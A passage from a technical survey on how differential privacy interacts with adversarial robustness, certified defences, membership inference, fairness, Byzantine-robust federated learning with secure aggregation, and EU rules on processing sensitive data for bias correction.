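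| CIFAR-10, ε = 3 | 54.6 | 66.0 | 33.7 | 43.1 | 24.4 |

On MNIST, the combined model is as accurate as the private one on unaltered images but loses 21 percentage points of accuracy under attack. On the two harder datasets, both figures fall.

Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, studied why it is hard to train a model that is both robust and private. For a simple problem with two linearly separable classes, they compared the gap between error under attack and ordinary error for models trained with and without privacy. Private training adds a term that depends on the number of input dimensions, which makes a robust model even harder to learn.

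A linear model shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose an image has 784 pixels of brightness 0.5, and private training has left random errors of standard deviation 0.01 in the weights. On an unaltered image these errors mostly cancel, changing the score by about 0.14. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can match the sign of each change to the sign of the error in that pixel's weight, so the effects add up to about 0.63.

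### Private training without adversarial training

Some earlier experiments found that DP-SGD alone makes models easier to fool. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that poor settings explain much of this. A trainer can change the learning rate and the clipping norm without affecting ε, although searching for good values loses some privacy.

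Bu and Zhang took a network pretrained on public images and retrained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, with differential privacy at ε = 2. They then attacked it with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. With a learning rate of 1/64, accuracy was 89.5% on unaltered images and 81.0% under attack, while the best non-private model reached 79.6% under attack. Raising the learning rate to 1/2 increased accuracy on unaltered images to 92.7% but reduced accuracy under attack to 27.0%. Someone who chose the settings with the best accuracy on unaltered images would wrongly blame privacy for the loss of robustness.

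This result doesn't extend to all private models. When Bu and Zhang trained every layer of two networks to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, an attack of the same size lowered accuracy to between 0% and about 10%, with or without privacy. They didn't search for robust settings in this experiment, so better settings might have helped.

Robust settings also don't replace adversarial training when the attacks are larger. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 and ε = 2, the private model with robust settings was right 40% of the time. Adversarial training raised this to 54%, and adversarial training without privacy reached 67%. Bu and Zhang's claim that private models can be more robust than non-private ones rests mainly on comparisons of models that had no adversarial training. When both were trained adversarially, the private model was 13 percentage points less accurate than the non-private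 one at this size of attack.

### Certificates from noise at prediction time

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against alterations that the search missed. A certificate is a proof that, for one input, no alteration up to a given size changes the model's answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) derives such proofs from the mathematics of DP. Its method, PixelDP, treats an image as a dataset and its pixels as the records. It adds noise inside the network at every prediction, which hides a small change to the image much as DP-SGD's noise hides one patient's record.

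PixelDP and DP-SGD use the same inequality for different purposes. DP-SGD applies it to two neighbouring datasets, so ε limits what the trained model reveals about a patient, while PixelDP applies it to two versions of one image, so ε limits how much the model's scores differ between them. PixelDP doesn't protect the training data, as Phan and colleagues point out, so a model with ε = 0.5 for altered images may have memorised every patient's record.

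The method first scales an early layer so that a change of total size ρ in the image changes the layer's outputs by at most ρ in total. It then adds Laplace noise of scale ρ/ε to each output. With ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the scale is 0.2. The later layers use only the noisy outputs, so they can't weaken the guarantee. The model runs many times with fresh noise, which gives a statistical lower bound on the average score of the top answer and an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The answer is certified if

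lower bound on top score > e^(2ε) × upper bound on runner-up + (1 + e^ε)δ

Suppose a model with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 chooses among three diagnoses, and the top diagnosis scores at least 0.80 and the runner-up at most 0.15. An alteration of size ρ can divide the first score by at most e^0.5, about 1.65, and multiply the second by at most the same factor. The top score is then at least about 0.49 and the runner-up at most about 0.25, so the diagnosis stays the same. Equivalently, 0.80 is greater than 0.15 × e^(2ε), which is about 0.41. These scores would pass this test for any ε below about 0.84. With the noise fixed, ε grows in proportion to the size of the alteration, so the certificate covers changes of up to about 0.167 instead of 0.1.

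The noise also makes the image harder to classify. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested PixelDP on transformers in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*. They set the Gaussian noise according to ρ, the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 84.8% at ρ = 0.03, to 70.2% at ρ = 0.1 and to 43.0% at ρ = 0.3. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, alters each by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Thakkar and colleagues trained against changes of up to eight steps in every number, so PixelDP's guarantee covers much smaller attacks.

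Yan and colleagues also found two ways the method can fail. The original Laplace version fell to 28.9% accuracy even at ρ = 0.03. The standard bound on the first layer's sensitivity was so loose for transformers that it shrank the weights about 123 times more than a tighter bound would have, leaving the useful signal only about 4% as strong as the noise. With the tighter bound, accuracy recovered to 85.5%. Yan and colleagues adapted an existing privacy proof to certify the repaired models. In a model built for ρ = 0.1, 64.3% of answers were both correct and certified against changes of length 0.03.

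The other failure came from adding the noise after the first attention block, which combines information from different parts of the image. Accuracy stayed at its noise-free level because training had made the noise irrelevant. But there was no known limit on how much the earlier layers could amplify a change to the image, so the noise provided no certified protection against altered images.

PixelDP and adversarial training work well together. The certificate depends on the noise and the scores at prediction time, not on how the model was trained, so training can aim for a wider margin between the top two scores. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, combining the two methods raised certified accuracy on all three small-image datasets. On the house-number photographs, the model got stuck predicting the most common digit when training used both noise and attacks from the start. Training with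 noise first and adding the attacks later solved the problem. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

Other researchers have extended the connection between DP and robustness. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies models against an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the input. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses certified robustness to protect the privacy of the person who submits an input. For example, if every scan close to a patient's own gives the same diagnosis, someone who sees only the diagnosis can't tell which of those scans the patient submitted.

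### A certified model that is also private

Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, combine private training with certificates in a method called DP-CERT. At prediction time, it uses randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise directly to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p_A, the runner-up has probability p_B and the noise has standard deviation s, the certificate covers changes of length up to

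r = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, r is about 0.23.

A model must be trained on noisy images to classify them correctly. DP-CERT therefore makes several noisy copies of each training record and averages their gradients with the gradient of the original. It clips this average once, so one patient can still change the sum of the gradients by at most C, however many copies there are. The copies therefore cause no additional privacy loss. Smoothing causes none either, because it happens after training.

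Wu and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 3 and s = 0.25. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change of length 0.25.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no privacy | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT with random noise | 87.6% | 41.8% |
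| DP-CERT with an attack search | 87.9% | 44.3% |

DP-CERT loses about two percentage points of ordinary accuracy but certifies many more images. The first two models had never trained on noisy images, so the table mostly shows the benefit of doing so. Measuring the effect of privacy would require a non-private model trained with the same noise. All the models were also pretrained on public data.

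The attack search added little, and it performed worse than random noise at higher noise levels on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues recommend random noise because it takes much less computation, and they advise using few copies because adding more made almost no difference.

They also measured how sharply the loss responds to small changes in each test image. After DP-SGD training on MNIST, the loss was very sensitive to changes in some images, which makes those images easier to attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping causes this, because it limits the influence of rare and difficult examples, so the model learns them poorly. If so, clipping may harm small groups in two ways, by lowering the model's accuracy for them and by making its remaining correct predictions easier for an attack to change.

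### Membership inference against robust models

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes experiments from 2019 in which Song and others tested six defences against altered inputs. All six made membership inference more successful than it was against the same model without a defence.

One reason is that the model has to fit every alteration of a training record within distance ρ, which can increase that record's influence on θ. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) measures the intensity of adversarial training by how much it enlarges the gradients, and links greater intensity to weaker privacy. In the example with two measurements, the length of the patient's gradient grew 13%, from 0.167 to 0.189.

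The effect isn't inevitable, however. Thakkar and colleagues tracked a simple membership inference attack during training. On CIFAR-10, the attack became steadily more successful against the adversarially trained model, and after about 100 passes through the data it worked better than it did against an undefended model. Meanwhile, accuracy kept rising on the training images but not on new ones. On Fashion-MNIST, where the adversarially trained model had not begun to overfit, the attack worked less well than it did against the undefended model. The conflict therefore seems to come largely from overfitting, which a trainer can monitor and often reduce by stopping earlier.

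DP-SGD addresses the problem more directly, because clipping caps a record's influence however large its gradient becomes. When Thakkar and colleagues combined DP-SGD with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack was right about 50% to 52% of the time in every class, close to guessing. A stronger attack might do better, but the DP guarantee limits that attack too. DP-SGD can therefore resolve this conflict, but the combined models lose substantial accuracy.

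### Uneven accuracy and its remedies

Adversarial training can also make accuracy uneven across classes, as Han Xu and others reported in 2021. They analysed the effect with a model that Bu and Zhang also use, in which one class varies more than the other. In a simple version, a blood marker has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in healthy patients, and mean 6 and standard deviation 2 in ill patients. The two classes are equally common. The hospital flags everyone above a threshold, and an attacker can shift any patient's marker by ρ = 1.

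| Goal | Threshold | Healthy patients flagged | Ill patients missed | Healthy flagged, under attack | Ill missed, under attack | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error without attack | 2.22 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Lowest error under attack | 2.66 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Equal errors without attack | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
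| Lowest error under attack, ill patients counted twice | 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

A shift of 1 is one standard deviation for healthy patients but half of one for ill patients. Raising the threshold therefore prevents more errors under attack than it causes, so adversarial training moves it from 2.22 to 2.66. Ill patients were already harder to classify, and the hospital then misses 4.7% of them instead of 3.0%, even when nobody attacks. False alarms among healthy patients fall from 1.3% to 0.4%.

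Fairness constraints can make a model easier to attack. Tran and others argued in 2022 that they can move the decision boundary closer to the data, so that a smaller alteration is enough to cross it. In the hospital example, requiring equal error rates on unaltered records lowers the threshold to 2.00, closer to the dense cluster of healthy patients. An attacker can then get 15.9% of them flagged, and the average error under attack rises from 9.6% to 11.3%. But the effect depends on which way the constraint moves the boundary. A constraint that raised the threshold slightly above 2.22 would have made the model more robust.

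One remedy is to give more weight to the class that adversarial training protects less. If the hospital counts each ill patient twice, the threshold becomes 2.33, where the attacker succeeds equally often against both classes. The hospital then misses 9.1% of ill patients under attack instead of 12.1%, but false alarms under attack rise from 4.8% to 9.1%, and the average error rises from 8.5% to 9.1%. In practice, the right weight is unknown, but the hospital can limit each class's error under attack and use a multiplier to find the weight. No weight makes the two classes' errors equal both with and without an attack, because equal errors require a threshold of 2.33 under attack and 2.00 without one.

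More recent work hasn't settled how common these conflicts are. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) still lists privacy and fairness among the risks that adversarial training can worsen. Waheed and colleagues add that nobody has comprehensively evaluated how factors such as model size, dataset size and distance to the decision boundary affect such interactions. Their software library runs attacks, defences and fairness measures through one interface so others can test combinations.

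Private training complicates the remedy because clipping can shorten a patient's gradient again after extra weight has lengthened it, just as clipping can defeat RaCO-DP's fairness limits. Clipping can also move the threshold in the same direction as adversarial training. Bu and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a private classifier is more robust than the ordinary one if the private threshold lies between the ordinary and robust thresholds, which here are 2.22 and 2.66. They argue that clipping makes such a threshold a possible stopping point, because it gives every patient's gradient the same length and lets the two classes balance. The same balance seems to hold at many other thresholds, so their argument doesn't show that private training will stop in this range.

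If it does stop there, the added robustness disadvantages the ill patients, because every threshold above 2.22 misses more of them than the ordinary model does. The hospital should therefore measure errors under attack separately for ill and healthy patients.

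## Training across many data holders, some of them hostile

Suppose that 100 hospitals want to train one model together, but none of them may hand over its patients' records. In federated training, the records stay where they are and a central server coordinates the work. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, break each round into four steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters θ to every hospital.
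2. Each hospital computes an update on its own records, such as the average gradient of the loss.
3. The server collects the updates and combines them, usually by averaging.
4. The server uses the result to change θ.

From here on, n is the number of hospitals, or workers, and each worker has m records. Up to f workers are hostile and may send anything. Researchers call these workers Byzantine, a term that also covers workers that send nonsense because of a software fault.

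Keeping the records at each hospital doesn't make them private. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from the gradients workers send. The hospitals therefore need to hide their updates from the server, but the server needs to examine them to find the hostile ones.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose five hospitals train a model with a single parameter by averaging their updates. Four honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth wants the average to be −1, it sends −9, because (4 − 9)/5 = −1. A hostile data holder that can guess the others' updates can produce any average it wants.

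The median is much harder to move. The five values in order are −9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the hostile hospital had sent 9 or 9 million. With many parameters, the server can take the median of each coordinate. Another robust rule, the trimmed mean, discards the few largest and few smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. No rule can work in general if half or more of the workers are hostile, because the server can't tell which workers are honest.

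Lycklama and colleagues show that when the server averages the workers' updates, one hostile worker can plant a backdoor in a single round. They trained one network to recognise digits and another to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 30 or 40 workers in each round. The backdoors included reading 7s as 1s and classifying green cars as birds. The hostile worker trained its own copy of the model to make these mistakes, then multiplied its update by 30 for the digits or by 100 for the photographs so that the update would still have an effect after averaging.

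### How privacy noise helps a hostile worker hide

If the hospitals don't trust the server with their updates, each one can clip its gradients and add noise before sending anything, so that its messages satisfy differential privacy. This is DP-SGD, except that every worker adds noise instead of the server adding it once.

In the example with five hospitals, noise with a standard deviation of 3 might turn the honest updates into −1.6, 4.2, 0.3 and 2.9. The hostile hospital can then set the median anywhere from 0.3, by sending a very low number, to 2.9, by sending a very high one. Without the noise, the median was 1.0 whatever it sent. Its number doesn't need to be extreme, because −2 has the same effect as −9 and looks no stranger than the honest −1.6.

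Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, work out how much this costs. They assume a curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. Each worker's messages must satisfy (ε, δ)-DP for every one of its records. Let d be the number of parameters, and let G measure how much the honest workers' data differ, so that G² is a bound on the average squared distance between one honest worker's gradient and the honest average. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the training error of any algorithm that is both private and robust is at least

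d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)G²

The first term is the error due to privacy alone. Changing one record moves a hospital's average by about 1/m, so the noise that hides the change needs a standard deviation of about 1/(εm) in each coordinate, or a variance of 1/(ε²m²). Summing over the d coordinates multiplies this variance by d, and averaging over n workers divides it by n.

The second term is the additional error from combining privacy with robustness. To derive it, Allouah and colleagues place one real hospital among n − 1 invented ones, f of which hold only the value −1 and the others only +1. Any n − f of these hospitals could be the honest ones, so the server's answer has to be accurate for every such group. They show that such an answer also estimates the real hospital's own average, with an error at most about n/f times as large. But under the privacy constraint, no estimate of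 that average can have a squared error much below 1/(ε²m²). The error of the server's answer must therefore be at least about f/n of that amount.

The third term is the error due to robustness alone, and it arises because honest data holders can disagree. Suppose that the best parameter is 0 for nine hospitals and 1 for a tenth, and that one of the ten may be hostile. If the tenth is hostile, the right answer is 0. If it is honest and one of the others is hostile, the right answer is the honest average, 1/9. The server sees the same messages in both cases, so in one of them its answer is wrong by at least 1/18, or about 0.056. More records per hospital (m) or a larger privacy budget (ε) would not reduce this error, so neither appears in the term. The unusual hospital may treat a minority that the other nine rarely see, in which case a robust rule that discards its update makes the model worse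 for that minority.

### Which term is largest

The ratio of the first term to the second is d/f. With 10 hostile workers and 10,000 parameters, the term for privacy alone is 1,000 times the term for combining privacy with robustness. For n = 100, m = 1,000 and ε = 1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0000001. The third is 0.1 × G², so even modest differences between the hospitals can make it larger than either of the others.

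This ordering depends on which robust rule is used. The known guarantees for the median and similar rules have an extra factor of d in the second term, which makes it fd/(ε²nm²), or f times the first. In the example, the second term rises to 0.001, ten times the error from privacy alone. These guarantees are upper bounds on the error, so they don't prove that the median always does this badly.

As stated, the lower bound also applies only when ε is at most 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))), which is about 0.007 for 100 hospitals with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues explain that a different proof would remove this condition but give a somewhat weaker bound. The second term on its own requires only that ε is below 1 and that δ meets certain conditions.

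### A robust rule that checks every direction

Allouah and colleagues also give an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, a condition that generally excludes neural networks. In each round, an honest worker clips its gradients, averages them and adds noise, as in DP-SGD. The worker then mixes this noisy average with its previous message, in proportions that change during training, and sends the mixture to the server.

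This mixing, called momentum, averages out some of the noise over time, so honest workers' messages become more alike. The server then applies smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every possible group of n − f workers, it measures how much the group's messages vary in the direction where they vary most. It then averages the messages of the group with the smallest such variance. In the first example with five hospitals, the group without −9 varies least, and its average is 1.0.

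To see why directions matter, suppose the noise has standard deviation s in each of 10,000 coordinates, and 10 of 100 workers are hostile. All ten send the same message, which is too high by s in every coordinate. No single coordinate looks odd, so a coordinate-by-coordinate median moves a little in each one, and the squared errors add up over all 10,000. But the ten messages are shifted by a total distance of 100s along one diagonal direction, which raises the standard deviation of all 100 messages in that direction to about 30s. The 90 honest messages alone have a standard deviation of only about 12s even in the direction where they happen to vary most. SMEA would therefore leave out all or nearly all of the hostile messages. A single hostile message could remain, but it would move the average by only about a hundredth of s in each coordinate.

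SMEA is slow because it has to examine every group, and with 100 workers, 10 of them hostile, there are about 17 trillion groups. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) replaces it with a much faster rule called CAF. All workers start with a weight of 1. CAF finds the direction in which the weighted messages vary most and lowers each worker's weight according to its squared distance from the mean in that direction, so the most distant worker's weight drops to zero. It repeats this until the total weight is below n − 2f, then returns the weighted average from the step at which the largest variance was smallest. This takes at most 2f steps, or 20 with 10 hostile workers, and the guarantee is the same as SMEA's up to a constant.

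They compared CAF with older rules on MNIST, with 5 hostile workers out of 15, and on Fashion-MNIST, with 3 out of 13. When the hostile workers trained on false labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on both datasets, while the best of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median got just above 50%. This fits the theory about the extra factor of d. However, ε was 13.7, which could multiply an observer's odds by up to about 890,000. The noise was also only as much as a trusted server would have needed.

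### Trusted servers and new patients

The conflict between privacy and robustness depends on the server being curious. If the hospitals trust the server, it can apply a robust rule to the updates before adding noise, so the noise doesn't hide hostile updates from the rule. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) and Hopkins et al. (2022) showed that privacy and robustness then help each other, according to Allouah et al. (2023). This makes sense because both require that a few changed records have little effect on the result. An estimate that barely moves when somebody tampers with a record needs little noise to hide that record, and a private estimate can't react strongly to a few false records.

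The lower bound also concerns only the error on the training records. A hospital cares about new patients, and the error on them also includes the generalisation error, which is the difference between a model's performance on new data and on its training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues found in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (July 2026) that the conflict appears in the generalisation error only when privacy is fairly weak. As the noise increases from zero, this error first rises and then falls.

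The explanation involves membership inference by the hostile workers. Generalisation is good when swapping one training record barely changes the model, so in the worst attack in the proof, the hostile workers try to make the model depend heavily on a single record. They watch the honest workers' messages, guess whether that record is in the data, and push the model in a direction that depends on the guess. With little noise, the guess is often right, and adding noise gives them more room to push without SMEA detecting it. With a lot of noise, they can no longer tell whether the record is there, so their push no longer depends on it. In theory, this change happens where ε is comparable to √ln(1/δ), which is about 3.4 for δ = 10⁻⁵, but the theory does not determine the exact constant.

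Experiments with logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST showed the same rise and fall, and a neural network on CIFAR-10 showed a broadly similar pattern. The experiments used only seven workers, usually with one hostile, because SMEA is so slow.

Boudou and colleagues say, however, that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the weaker range, where the conflict remains. A low generalisation error also doesn't mean that a model is good. With enormous noise, the data have almost no effect on the model, so it does equally badly on the patients it was trained on and on new ones, and its generalisation error is close to zero.

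### Secure aggregation

Cryptography can reduce the noise needed to protect updates from a curious server. Suppose hospital A has the update 3 and hospital B has the update 5. They agree on a secret random number between 0 and 99, say 17, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so that numbers wrap round after 99. A adds the secret and sends 20. B subtracts it and sends 88, because 5 − 17 = −12, which wraps round to 88. The server adds the two messages and gets 108, which wraps round to 8, the correct sum.

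Neither message reveals anything on its own. If A's update had been 40 and the secret 80, A would also have sent 20. With more hospitals, every pair can share such a secret, called a mask, and all the masks cancel in the sum. If a hospital loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, so beforehand the hospitals give one another pieces of the information needed to reconstruct the masks. Two hospitals are too few in practice, because B can subtract its own 5 from the sum and learn A's update.

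Secure aggregation does not itself provide DP, since the sum can still reveal something about a patient. But it lets the hospitals divide the required noise among themselves. If the server sees only the sum, each of 100 hospitals can add noise with a tenth of the standard deviation that the sum needs.

Unfortunately, secure aggregation also hides the individual updates that a robust rule has to examine. If B is hostile and wants to add 50 to the total, it sends 38 instead of 88. The server gets 58, the same total that honest updates of 3 and 55 would give, and it can't compute a median from a sum. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop workers from submitting malformed updates. In principle, the hospitals could compute a median under encryption,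 but Lycklama and colleagues consider general-purpose methods for this to have too much overhead to be practical.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

Limiting the size of each update takes less computation. In the first example with five hospitals, suppose updates are limited to between −2 and 2. The hostile hospital can send nothing lower than −2, so the average falls from 1.0 to 0.4 instead of −1. The attacker still has some influence, but one worker can no longer dictate the result.

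The server can enforce the limit without seeing the updates by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden number satisfies some condition and reveals nothing else about the number. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, each worker commits to its update in a form that it can't change later and proves either that every coordinate is within a range or that the sum of the squares is below a limit. Because the arithmetic wraps around, a worker could pass off a large number as a small one in the second proof. Modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each coordinate is small enough to prevent this.

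Size limits stopped the single-round backdoors in Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, including three attacks designed with the limit in mind. Without a limit, a hostile worker that took part in every round could keep its backdoor working more than 95% of the time on the digits and 80% on the photographs. A suitable limit prevented this attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. But limits did much less against backdoors for rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style with a bar, or photographs of one airline's planes. Few honest workers have such examples, so few honest updates correct the mistake. This suggests that the hospitals would find it hardest to stop a backdoor aimed at patients from a small minority.

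### What the proofs cost

RoFL's proofs require a lot of computing and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 parameters and a limit on the sum of squares, creating the proof took 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. Each worker had to upload 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server needed about 20 seconds per worker to check the result. These requirements grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a network with 6.4 million parameters, like the one Yaghini and colleagues trained on CelebA, would require about an hour of computing and 1.8 GB of upload from every worker in each round.

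When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample of them, chosen after the workers have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of the coordinates in a hostile update break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all, however large the model is. Sampling doesn't work for a limit on the sum of squares, because a worker can cheat with a single coordinate that wraps round.

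RoFL's other weakness is that the server has to abandon the round if a proof fails, so one hostile worker can halt training by failing on purpose. EIFFeL removes the bad update and continues. Each worker splits its update and its proof into pieces and gives them to the other workers, who check the proof together. There are enough spare pieces that a limited number of hostile checkers can't falsify the outcome. EIFFeL can also enforce conditions other than size. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that with 100 workers, 10% of them hostile, it trained an MNIST model to the same accuracy as training without an attack, at 2.4 seconds per round. However, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) write in *Armadillo* that each worker's effort grows with the square of the number of workers, which they consider infeasible for mobile phones.

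Ma and colleagues' own system, also called Armadillo, removes bad updates with less work. Every worker encrypts its update under its own key and proves that the update is small. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a committee of workers helps it recover the sum of the keys, which lets it decrypt only the sum of the updates. For an update with 1,000 parameters, a worker took about 1 second to create the proofs and encrypt, and uploaded 166 KB. For one with 16,000 parameters, it took 15 seconds and uploaded 660 KB.

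Armadillo's main advantage is that it computes a sum in only three rounds of messages. ACORN-robust, an earlier system with the same protection, needs between 9 and 13 for 1,000 workers, depending on how many are hostile. The server has to wait for slow workers in every round. If the system can tolerate losing 10% of its workers in total, then with more rounds it can lose fewer in each and has to wait longer each time. In simulations with 1,000 workers, computing one sum took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. ACORN-robust's designers had not implemented it, so Ma and colleagues estimated its performance by counting and simulating its operations. The largest update they tested had about 16,000 parameters, and they regard very large models, such as language models, as out of scope.

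Some robust rules use more than the size of an update and still suit this approach. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses the FLTrust rule, which weights each update by measures such as how well its direction agrees with a reference. Each worker computes its own weight and proves that it did so correctly. SMEA and the median are harder to adapt because they compare workers with one another, which no worker can do alone.

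Size limits also work less well once the updates contain noise. Suppose the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, and 100 workers share the task of adding it. Each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, which has a total length of about 10. Even if clipping keeps every honest gradient to a length of at most 1, the limit on the noisy update has to be above 10. A hostile worker can put all of that length into one direction and have as much influence as ten honest workers. To prevent this, workers could prove that their gradients are within the limit before adding noise, but they would also have to prove that they had drawn the noise honestly.

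### Noise that cancels

Allouah and colleagues (2025) avoid proofs by using a compromise between masks and ordinary noise. In their algorithm, CafCor, every pair of workers shares a secret seed, from which both generate the same Gaussian noise in each round. One worker adds the noise to its update and the other subtracts it, so it cancels in the sum, like the number 17 in the masking example. Unlike a mask that is equally likely to be any number, which hides an update completely, this noise is limited in size, so the server can still compare the messages and apply CAF. Workers may also add a little independent noise that doesn't cancel. If hostile workers reveal their seeds to the server, the server can remove the noise they share with an honest worker, but not the noise that honest workers share with one another.

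CafCor's privacy guarantee covers a worker's whole dataset instead of one record. For strongly convex losses and similar data across workers, its error is of order (f + 1)d/(n²ε²), compared with d/(n²ε²) for a trusted server and d/(nε²) when every worker adds independent noise. With n = 100 workers, f = 9 of them hostile, CafCor's error is about ten times the trusted server's and a tenth of the error with independent noise. If the trimmed mean replaces CAF, the bound becomes fd/(nε²), which is nine times worse than with independent noise and no hostile workers.

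In experiments with 100 workers, 5 of them hostile, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. Training with a trusted server and no hostile workers reached the same accuracy, while training with independent noise reached roughly 30% at best. When the hostile workers also shared their seeds with the server, accuracy on MNIST fell by about 8 percentage points.

These results are good relative to the alternatives, but 83% is poor for MNIST, where ordinary training reaches about 99%. The privacy budget was also very large, between 26 and 40. Hiding a whole dataset is harder than hiding one record, but at ε = 26.4 the bound allows an observer's betting odds to grow by a factor of about 290 billion. The experiments show that cancelling noise can recover most of the benefit of a trusted server, but they don't show that the model would be useful at a budget small enough to give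 the hospitals a meaningful guarantee.

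## Fairness when the sensitive attribute must stay hidden

The hospital has to know its patients' ethnicity to find out whether its model misses a disease more often in one ethnic group, but privacy law restricts the collection of such data. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) explain in *Blind Justice* that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can't use its own "legitimate interests" to justify using sensitive attributes for fair training, and will often need explicit consent. Patients have reason to refuse, since the data can also be used to discriminate against them.

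A model that leaves out ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups very differently, because other features, such as the patient's postcode, may predict ethnicity. Without the attribute, the hospital also can't measure the difference.

### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act originally allowed only the providers (developers) of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader one, Article 4a. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

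Article 4a applies to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. A provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" process them if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if it meets six conditions:

- Other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, including pseudonymisation".
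- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- The data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

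The second paragraph of the article extends this permission, under the same conditions, to deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The possible bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A hospital that bought its model can therefore test it for bias on its own patients, but the provision does not require it to. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope.

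Under these conditions, a hospital that has deleted its patients' ethnicity data can't easily recheck the model a year later, and the ban on access by other parties makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor. A trained model can also still reveal information about the deleted records. The article requires privacy-preserving measures but names only pseudonymisation, so it's unclear whether the techniques below would satisfy it.

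### Computing on shares

Kilbertus and colleagues propose that nobody except the patient should see the attribute. Each patient splits it into two random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. The two organisations then compute on the shares together using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only an agreed result.

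To share an attribute z, the patient picks a random number r, sends r to the regulator and sends z − r to the hospital. The real system does its arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, but modulo 100 is enough for an example with three patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hospital's share | 64 | 38 | 11 | 13 |
| Regulator's share | 37 | 62 | 90 | 89 |

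The hospital adds its shares and gets 13, and the regulator gets 89. Together these make 102, which wraps round to 2, the number of patients in group 1. The hospital learns nothing about patient 1 from its share of 64, because every value of r was equally likely. The arithmetic resembles the masking in secure aggregation, but here the two organisations keep computing on the shares instead of stopping at a sum.

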